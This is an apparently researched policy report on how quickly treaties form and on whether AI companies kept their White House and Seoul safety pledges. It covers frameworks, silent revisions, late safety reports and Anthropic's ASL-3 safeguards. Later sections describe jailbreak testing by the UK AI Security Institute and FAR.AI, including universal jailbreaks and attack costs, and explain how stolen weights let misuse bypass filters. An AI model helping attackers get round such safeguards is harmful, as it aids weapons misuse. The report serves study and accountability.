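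The agency's member states adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force on 27 October 1986, and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987. Each needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. A state could consent by signing, if its own law allowed that. States that needed longer could apply the conventions provisionally.

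Using the IAEA, which already existed, probably saved years. The Soviet Union was already a member. It would have had reason to distrust a conference called by Western governments, and those governments might have refused a Soviet invitation. The agency also had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties. Without it, governments would first have had to agree on where to meet, who would attend and whose experts to trust.

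The conventions were also quick because they required little of states. The first requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident that could affect other countries, but lets each government decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Neither convention required governments to build or run their reactors more safely. A binding treaty on that subject, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, followed only in June 1994 and entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl. Even that treaty relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

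The Fukushima accident in Japan, which began on 11 March 2011, received the same top rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents. The IAEA's members responded almost as quickly, but with a non-binding plan of action, which they endorsed in September 2011. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to tighten the rules on reactor design. A diplomatic conference in February 2015 rejected the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

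The difference probably lies in what governments still had to agree on. After Chernobyl, they could fill an obvious gap at little cost by promising to warn each other of accidents. By the time of Fukushima in 2011, they had already made that promise, and the next step was to require expensive changes to existing reactors. Fukushima also contaminated other countries less than Chernobyl had. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation and led to tighter American regulation but no treaty. Other governments studied the accident and saw it as a failure the United States could correct by itself.

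### Other treaties that moved quickly

Some other well-known treaties were quick at one stage and slow at another. In the table, the start date for talks is the opening of formal negotiations, except for the Mine Ban Treaty, where it is the invitation that started the talks.

| Treaty | Talks began | Text adopted | Entered into force | Time to text | Time from text to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
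| Early Notification Convention | May 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | 4 months | 1 month |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 9 months | 15 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | 18 September 1997 | 1 March 1999 | 11 months | 17 months |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | 12 December 2015 | 4 November 2016 | 4 years | Under 11 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | 17 May 2024 | Not in force on 23 October 2026 | 25 months | Over 29 months |

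The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The nine months of formal talks came after a much longer delay. Two chemists warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy ozone, and manufacturers spent the next decade opposing regulation. By the time scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, the UN Environment Programme had organised years of talks, and governments had just adopted a framework treaty on research and cooperation. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, came to support international limits and could expect to sell substitutes. The Reagan administration, which opposed much other regulation, pressed for a strong agreement.

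The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can be fairly quick and still require large changes. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the 1990s, and governments later strengthened it. They have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. But the protocol came 13 years after the first scientific warning.

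Supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty moved quickly by going ahead without governments that disagreed. Talks in the usual disarmament forum, where any member could block a decision, had made little progress. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited countries to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Countries adopted the text in Oslo, and 122 signed it in December 1997, 14 months after the invitation. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. An AI treaty made this way could also be quick, but without the United States and China, it would not bind the two countries where most leading AI companies are based.

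The Paris Agreement was slow to negotiate but quick to enter into force. It needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Countries met this demanding threshold less than ten months after the agreement was adopted, helped by the United States and China joining on the same day in September 2016. Joining was easier because each country chooses its own target for cutting emissions, and that target is not legally binding. The agreement is therefore better evidence that governments can ratify quickly than that they can quickly agree to deep restrictions.

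### Which conditions hold for AI?

These cases suggest five conditions for a fast treaty: an institution that can organise the talks, a clear cause, cross-border harm, aligned interests, and an existing solution that governments can adopt. A few famous cases cannot prove that all five are necessary. The conditions also overlap, because governments are more likely to find a cause clear when they already want to act.

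A severe crisis and an existing institution are not enough to produce a treaty quickly, as COVID-19 showed. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty but did not adopt one until May 2025. They disagreed over access to vaccines and the sharing of samples, while the United States and China argued over where the virus came from. The United States did not join the final agreement.

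AI has no international institution comparable to the IAEA in 1986. The UN's scientific panel only advises. The Council of Europe can draft treaties, but China took no part in its AI negotiations. National institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute can test models but have no authority to negotiate for other countries.

**Cause.** Investigators could trace radioactive fallout to a particular reactor. After an AI failure, they might have to work out whether the model, the company using it or a malicious user caused it, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. Finding the cause would be easier if companies had to keep records and share them with investigators.

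**Cross-border harm** is the condition AI would meet most easily. People in many countries use the same models, and a failure or cyberattack could affect several countries at once. An incident confined to one country might lead to new domestic rules but no treaty, as Three Mile Island did.

Governments are furthest apart in their **interests**. The United States and China both see leadership in AI as a source of economic and military power. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that the US has no incentive to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies itself, and that China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential model weights. But rivals can still reach some agreements, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in 1986.

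Part of a solution exists. Companies and governments have written down what testing and risk thresholds might involve, much as the IAEA had written guidelines before Chernobyl. They have not agreed which thresholds should apply or how outsiders could check compliance. A treaty requiring governments to report serious AI incidents to one another would need neither agreed thresholds nor outside checks, and would be the closest equivalent to the first Chernobyl convention. A treaty restricting how companies train models would be closer to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, or might require more of governments than that convention does.

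### Preparing the treaty before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House in March 2026, concluded that better summits and clearer principles would not end the deadlock. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when inaction becomes too damaging, which could happen after a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or a loss of control over an AI system. They do not want such a crisis, but they advise preparing for one because the opportunity it creates will be brief.

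The paper recommends that governments draft "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks in advance, with separate parts that negotiators could use as needed. The drafts would include agreed red lines, meaning AI risks that governments consider unacceptable. National AI institutes would get formal powers to respond to a crisis, and governments would decide beforehand which events trigger those powers. The paper also calls for emergency channels between governments, technical means of shutting models down, and better information sharing by companies.

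The Chernobyl conventions are evidence that having a text ready helps, since experts drafted them in under four weeks with the help of earlier guidelines. The three crises that Wilkinson and colleagues study in detail are weaker evidence for treaties. The 2007–08 financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and new international banking standards, neither of which is legally binding in itself. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 mainly strengthened national authorities and helped clarify norms for states, and the pandemic is partly a warning. These cases show that crises can lead to new institutions and standards, and that preparation helps, but none produced a deep treaty within months.

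A prepared draft also cannot resolve governments' conflicting interests. They might agree on red lines while the risks seem distant, then reject them once a rival appears close to crossing one. A crisis could also make them accept a badly designed text because it is the only one available. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises often produce rules, but not reliably good ones.

In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long a much deeper agreement would take. The United States, China and other countries would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems that do not act as intended. They would check compliance by recording the activity of computer chips and inspecting data centres. Guest counts from the point when policymakers and the public in the United States and China become so worried about extreme risks that drastic measures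 are politically possible.

Guest estimated about a 40% chance that the two countries would then negotiate seriously. If they did, he expected a signed agreement about four years after the shift in opinion, with a 90% range of two to eight years. He gave the agreement about a 70% chance of being in force or mostly followed within six months of signature, because frightened governments would have reason to act at once.

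He began with five groups of past agreements, whose average lead times ranged from 2.9 to 9.4 years. For multilateral agreements since 1945, the average was 2.9 years from the first written proposal to signature. His weighted average came to 4.5 years, which he shortened slightly because he expected fear to speed up the talks. Without the group of agreements that let the IAEA inspect nuclear material in individual countries, the weighted average would be about 3.3 years.

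The estimate depends heavily on judgement, including how much weight to give each group, and it doesn't include the time before opinion shifts. Still, four years is more plausible than five months for a treaty that involves inspections and restrictions on training. The Chernobyl conventions are a better guide for a treaty that only requires governments to warn each other.

### Clauses that save time

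Negotiators can use a treaty's final clauses, which cover matters such as ratification and amendment, to shorten the wait between an agreed text and binding rules. The main options are a low threshold for entry into force, provisional application, and annexes that governments can update without ratifying the treaty again.

A low threshold lets the first willing states begin without waiting for the rest. The Early Notification Convention needed three states, while the UN's 1992 climate framework convention needed 50. But a low threshold does not make governments ratify. A convention on which country's courts will hear business disputes needed only two parties, and still took from 2005 to 2015 to enter into force. The AI convention had one ratification in October 2026, so it would not have met even a threshold of three.

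A treaty can also take effect with too few important countries, so some treaties set the threshold for entry into force by economic weight instead of the number of states. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003) gives the example of a 2001 agreement on jute, which required participants accounting for 60% of the trade. For an AI treaty, negotiators could require participants to account for a minimum share of the world's computing power used to train models. The treaty would then not take effect without the main AI powers, but those powers could also delay it.

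Provisional application means that a state applies a treaty before it has entered into force for that state. States that had only promised provisional application counted towards the jute agreement's threshold. The most successful example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the result of the 1947 tariff talks. Governments applied it provisionally from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

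Provisional application can create legal obligations. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, because it had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally. Because provisional application can be binding, it is more useful than a political promise, but also riskier for a government whose parliament has not yet approved the treaty. Some constitutions restrict it for that reason. A state can normally end provisional application by announcing that it does not intend to join the treaty.

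The third device saves time when rules need revising. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties that cannot reach consensus can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, six months after official notification. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that countries must ratify. This lets governments respond to new evidence while keeping some control over how far the treaty can expand.

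The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar procedure for its lists of dangerous chemicals. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the parties agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. This took 27 months even though no new ratification was needed, because governments still had to agree on what to add.

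An AI treaty could use such an annex for the details most likely to become outdated, such as the tests a developer must run or the capabilities that require extra safeguards. The main text would set out the duty to test and the limits on what the parties may change by vote. The Council of Europe convention has no such annex and no clause on provisional application. Every party must accept an amendment, so revising the convention could be as slow as bringing it into force.

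## Did the companies keep their pledges, and on time?

A company can act on a pledge without waiting for ratification, so it is responsible for any delay after signing. By the end of 2024, the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments had published evidence of doing about half of what they promised. By September 2026, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, ten of them by the deadline of 10 February 2025. Fewer had published one with the contents they had promised.

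### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the pledge's wording, and scored all 16 signatories. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed it had met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

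The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The earlier signers' two extra months can hardly explain that gap, and the researchers suspect that the commitments suited their businesses better.

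| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The lowest score is for the commitment with the most direct bearing on security. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to answer requests it would have refused. The companies promised to restrict access to the weights to staff who need it, store them securely and watch for insider threats. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which has a zero in the text and full marks in a table. With full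 marks for Palantir, the average would be 23% and ten companies would have zero.)

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything about what they did, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could undermine it, but they point out that some disclosure is possible, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points.

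Some companies also had few model weights to protect, because they mostly do not develop models. The scoring treats such cases unevenly. Companies that make no audio or image models got full credit for marking AI-generated content, while companies with few models of their own could get a zero for protecting weights. The eight companies that do make audio or image models averaged 84% on marking content.

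The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their pledges. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. But the researchers sometimes rejected a company's own account. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

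The study cannot show what the pledge caused. The researchers' automated searches covered company actions from the start of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures, so a company could earn points for work it had finished before signing. The researchers also did not score the same companies before the pledge or compare them with companies that never signed. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but companies would do that anyway to sell their products. The 53% is therefore best read as the share of the pledge that companies were willing and able to document.

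### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Seoul pledge had a deadline, so it is easier to check whether companies kept it. Most of the dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study that collected every public version of the companies' frameworks.

| Result | Signatories and dates |
|---|---|
| Published before the pledge | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
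| Published between the pledge and the deadline | Naver (June 2024), Magic (July 2024), Meta (3 February 2025), G42 (6 February), Microsoft (8 February), Amazon (9 February) |
| Published a draft on the day | xAI (10 February; final version 20 August 2025) |
| Published late | Cohere (11 February), Nvidia (17 February) |
| Published a similar document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung |
| On no list of publishers | Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax, 01.AI |

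Two groups tracked the pledges, using different criteria. One was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and first proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) named twelve companies that had published such a policy, and mentioned IBM and Samsung only in a footnote. A company gets on the list by publishing a policy for severe risks, however weak its contents.

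The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had done everything they promised, and published the results nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had fallen short on at least one part of the pledge. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The two methods gave different results for Meta, which published a framework a week early and is on METR's list, but was among the ten that the Midas Project said fell short. The grades involve more judgement than the list, and a reader who thinks the pledge left companies free to choose their methods might grade more generously.

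The number of companies with published frameworks has not changed since. The same twelve appear in METR's December 2025 list and in Zhu's collection of September 2026, nineteen months after the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework. Other companies without one include France's Mistral, so this is not limited to Chinese companies.

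Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that neither Mistral nor Z.ai had done so by June 2026. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies keep a safety framework and send updates to the EU's AI Office.

### What did the frameworks contain?

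The Seoul companies also promised that their frameworks would set risk thresholds and the consequences of crossing them. METR checked which frameworks included both.

| Promised content | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Only six companies had all three on both dates: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. That is half of the publishers and fewer than a third of the signatories. Cohere had none of the three. Its framework mostly covers risks to its business customers, such as malware and insecure code, and contains little about catastrophic risks.

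METR's count is also generous, because it records whether a framework mentions a threshold, not whether the threshold would constrain anyone. xAI's draft described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk, and its final version described ones that it "may utilize". Meta promised to protect a dangerous model against theft as far as was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. When the companies promised in Seoul not to release a model whose risks they could not control, they made no exception for what competitors might do.

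Even where the frameworks are firm, they differ in what they require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers set different risk tiers, test at different intervals and promise different responses, such as pausing development or deleting a model's weights.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, gives the most detailed grading. It scores the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

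They scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the company used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. They also found that most companies kept discretion over major decisions, such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would ultimately decide. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether a company had crossed its own threshold, let alone whether it had responded as it had promised in Seoul.

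Stelling and colleagues measured the frameworks against mature industries, a much higher standard than the Seoul text, so an 18% score does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promise. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They also graded only what companies wrote, so the scores do not show how carefully a company tests its models or whether it follows its framework.

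The Future of Life Institute tried to cover practice as well. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies completed. The grades for safety frameworks appear below, beside SaferAI's range and the Midas Project's grades.

| Assessment | What it graded | Highest | Lowest |
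|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Whether 16 signatories did everything they promised in Seoul | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | 12 published frameworks, on 65 criteria | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Risk management by nine companies, including two that never signed and published no framework | Anthropic, B- | DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

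Anthropic came first in all three, which is some evidence that the grades reflect real differences between the companies. But the letter grades do not measure compliance. Z.ai received a D- without publishing a framework, largely because the reviewers gave credit for China's regulations, whereas Mistral got an F for the same omission.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, and argued that customers can add the safety controls they need to such models. This argument is about how to make AI safe and does not explain why Mistral failed to publish the document it had promised.

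The institute also judged that publishing a framework is much quicker than carrying it out. Two years after the Seoul summit, it listed Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on it. Its judgement of Anthropic rests on the company's own answer to the survey.

### Did companies explain their changes?

The Seoul pledge lets companies change their approach if they explain the changes in public. To test how well they did this, Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Of these changes, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, about a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

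Companies published some account of their changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Those accounts left out 30% of the significant changes. For another 34%, the company named the general area but not what had changed or in which direction. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level partly by AI progress at twice the pace of 2020–2024. It dropped the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta was more open about a larger change in April 2026, recording in its log that the response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

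xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In June 2026, it dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a standard test, and replaced it with a general statement that risks must be acceptable. This looks like one of the clearer breaches of the Seoul pledge, since the company changed its framework repeatedly and never gave the reasons it had promised to give.

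Zhu's percentages are less certain than the individual examples. He used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the classification, and no other person checked his decisions. The models' classifications often differed on whether a vague announcement counted as disclosing a change, but they agreed that most changes weakened the pledges. Zhu also published the text behind each decision.

### Late and missing safety reports

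The evidence that a company followed its safety framework usually comes in a report published with each new model. Both pledges include such reports, but at the end of 2024, only five of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues studied had published safety evaluations of their main model: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Even companies in that group sometimes published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a short initial safety document. The company said the release was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge. The company replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

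OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. That defence is hard to fault under the White House text, which covers only models more powerful than earlier ones. It also shows how much the promise depends on the company's description of its own product.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety report some six weeks later. An adviser to the company said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but at first nobody outside could see the results.

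None of these delays broke a deadline, because the companies never said how soon after a release they would publish a report. A report published weeks later may still satisfy the wording of the pledge, but by then millions of people may be using the model. Outsiders also lose the chance to object before the release, which is much of the reason for asking for a report.

The most serious recent allegation concerns OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project in September. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing assessments of risks, including people losing control of a model, and had not done so. This is a watchdog's accusation, not a regulator's ruling. But if it is right, the consequences could be greater than in the earlier cases, because California now requires large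 developers to comply with their own published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

### Has anyone followed up the New Delhi pledges?

None of the assessments above checks the New Delhi commitments of February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's index, published five months later, records whether companies signed or reported under the Seoul pledge, the EU code of practice and the G7's reporting framework, but has no entry for New Delhi.

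The companies have until the 2027 summit to publish their data on how people use AI, so it is too early to call them late. An outside group could already record which companies have started, as the Midas Project did for the Seoul pledges. It would have to decide whether to count new editions of data that Anthropic was already publishing before the pledge. The second commitment, to improve testing in under-represented languages, will be harder to assess because the companies did not say how much improvement would be enough.

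### Which promised acts came quickly?

Companies were quickest where they had promised one visible act by a fixed date. Naver published its framework 27 days after the Seoul summit. Most of the others published close to the deadline. Five of the ten companies that met it did so in the last eight days, and two more published within a week after it. The timing suggests that the deadline determined how fast the companies worked, although they may have finished much of the work earlier and held it back for the Paris summit.

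Companies took longer to keep pledges that required more than publishing a document. xAI said in its draft that it would revise the framework within three months, but the final version took more than six. The White House signatories promised in 2023 to share information about risks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, did not announce an agreement to do so until 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the forum confirmed in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had shared it or what kinds of incident it covered.

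The White House commitments have no deadlines, so a company without a programme to detect insider threats can say it is still working on one. Seventeen months after the first seven companies signed, Wang and colleagues found public evidence of such a programme at only one of them, Anthropic.

Every Seoul signatory that METR counts as having published a framework had done so by 17 February 2025, one week after the deadline. None of the other eight joined the list over the next nineteen months. The companies faced no penalty for missing the deadline, and they had no new one to meet after the Paris summit.

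## Did the early pledges reduce risk?

A pledge reduces risk only if it makes a company act more safely than it otherwise would have. The strongest example is Anthropic's 2023 promise to add stronger safeguards before releasing more dangerous models, which it did in 2025. Outside tests show that safeguards of this kind can make some misuse much harder. But the promise may not have been the main reason Anthropic added them, and in February 2026 the company dropped the most demanding part of it.

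### Kept promises and easy promises

By the mid-1990s, a group of political scientists and lawyers had found that states mostly comply with treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted this finding but argued that high compliance may mean only that the treaties required little. Governments choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend much effort negotiating one they expect to break.

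They illustrated the problem with an imaginary school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. Counting kept promises is misleading in the same way if it ignores how hard they were to keep.

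To correct for this, Downs and colleagues considered an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires signatories to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the researchers suggested two rough estimates. One compares the promise with what the signatories were doing when they signed, and the other compares it with what they would have done if the earlier trend had continued.

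They also used a simple model to show why deep agreements are harder to keep. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100%, and both gain if both cut them. Each gains even more by cheating while the other complies, and as the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the deal. In their example, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. For cuts of more than about 37%, even the threat of ending cooperation forever is not enough.

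The numbers do not apply to AI companies, but the reasoning does. If bad publicity is the only penalty for breaking a pledge, companies will tend to keep the easy promises and drop the difficult ones. The White House scores fit this pattern, since companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content and lowest on protecting model weights, although secrecy may explain part of the difference.

The Seoul pledge required little of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had safety frameworks. It probably led the other companies to adopt frameworks sooner, but it is much less clear whether it changed how they tested or protected their models.

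At least one company referred to the White House pledge in its rules. In its first safety framework, Anthropic (2023) promised to guard model weights "in keeping with our commitments earlier this year" and to set up the insider-threat programme that Wang and colleagues later found evidence of. A company worried about theft might have set up such a programme without the pledge.

### What Anthropic promised and what it built

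In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time, and probably its competitors', at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

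Anthropic made an if-then commitment. If a model reached ASL-3, the company would pause training or delay the release unless it had the matching safeguards in place. It also committed not to treat a dangerous model as acceptable just because other companies' models were equally dangerous.

The ASL-3 measures demanded much more of Anthropic than the ASL-2 measures. The ASL-2 measures overlapped substantially with the White House pledge, and the company had already promised many of them. It expected the ASL-3 measures to be "difficult, binding constraints" that would take substantial effort and might become relevant within a year or two.

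The early pledges became relevant after 20 months, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* presents this as a precaution that the policy allowed, but also says the policy required the higher standard whenever the company had not determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic may therefore have had less choice than the word "precaution" suggests.

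The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers as they appear. They block a narrow class of content that could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that bypass a model's safeguards across many different requests. It also offered rewards to outsiders who found such techniques and monitored use of the model for signs of new ones.

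Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and employees' computers could run only approved software. Another control limited how fast data could leave secure systems. A model's weights are so large that a thief would need either a long time or an unusually large transfer that might set off an alarm.

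The classifiers used extra computing power, which Anthropic described as moderate, and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The promise therefore required some sacrifice, though less than a promise to abandon a model would have.

Anthropic also began preparing safeguards before its models required them. Its version history (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan for real-time classifiers from October 2024, seven months before the release of Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company began implementing the Level 3 standard even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it.

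### Do such safeguards make misuse harder?

The UK's AI Security Institute tests companies' safeguards by trying to get round them. Its *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Experts took about 40 times as long to find a biological misuse jailbreak in the newer one. According to the British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours. The institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

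A second comparison better isolates the effect of safeguards because it uses only one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher described testing a model on a narrow group of biological requests and then on other harmful requests. Jailbreaking the model took about five hours for the biological requests and about ten minutes for the others. The most likely explanation for this thirtyfold difference is that the company had put more work into safeguards against the biological requests.

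AISI reached a similar conclusion. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute usually attributes differences between systems to the effort and resources that companies put into building and testing defences; more capable models do not automatically become safer.

In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI found large differences in how well companies' models resisted misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four models, tested under the same conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each failed after less than $300 of estimated spending.

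All four companies had signed the Seoul pledge and published a safety framework, so neither step guarantees strong safeguards. It is harder to judge from these results whether a pledge helps at all, because the sample includes no company that never signed.

Several hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for people with modest resources and expertise, whom ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop. It is a much smaller obstacle for a government or a skilled criminal group. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, other attackers can use it too, and protection then depends on how quickly the company notices and fixes the weakness. All these tests measure how difficult misuse is, not how many attacks were prevented.

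### Did the promise cause the safeguards?

Anthropic (2026) credited its policy with pushing it to build the ASL-3 classifiers. It had hoped that staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model and so finish them sooner, an effect it called an "internal forcing function". The company knows its own decisions best, but it is not neutral, and it made this claim while defending a rewrite that weakened the policy.

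The safeguards give the statement some support because they concentrate on the kinds of weapons that the policy treated as the most urgent misuse risk. A company responding mainly to customer complaints would probably have started with more common problems, such as fraud.

But Anthropic's managers were already worried about these weapons when they wrote the policy, and that worry could have led them to build the classifiers even if they had promised nothing. This is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it predicts nearly everything the company did.

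Both estimates that Downs and colleagues proposed make the effect look smaller. Anthropic was already using a classifier to identify harmful requests and answers in 2023, so ASL-3 improved on an existing practice. Other companies have since built classifiers against biological misuse too, which suggests the industry was moving in this direction, although Anthropic's example may have influenced them.

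Customers are another possible cause. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system for detecting misuse that the company had developed with more than 100 of them. Some attackers had stolen business customers' login details to misuse AI models, so those customers had a direct interest in monitoring, but they also wanted privacy. Anthropic agreed not to retain eligible customers' data from its Fable 5 models until the system was ready, although it considers being able to monitor use important for detecting misuse. Customers can therefore push a company towards either stronger or weaker monitoring. The announcement came more than a year after ASL-3, so it is only indirect evidence about the 2025 decision.

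The effects of liability and reputation are harder to separate from those of the pledge. Any developer would fear lawsuits and bad publicity if someone used its model in an attack. But a public promise increases both risks, because regulators can treat a broken promise as deception and journalists can quote it. That added pressure is part of the pledge's effect, so only the pressure that would have existed without the pledge counts as a rival cause.

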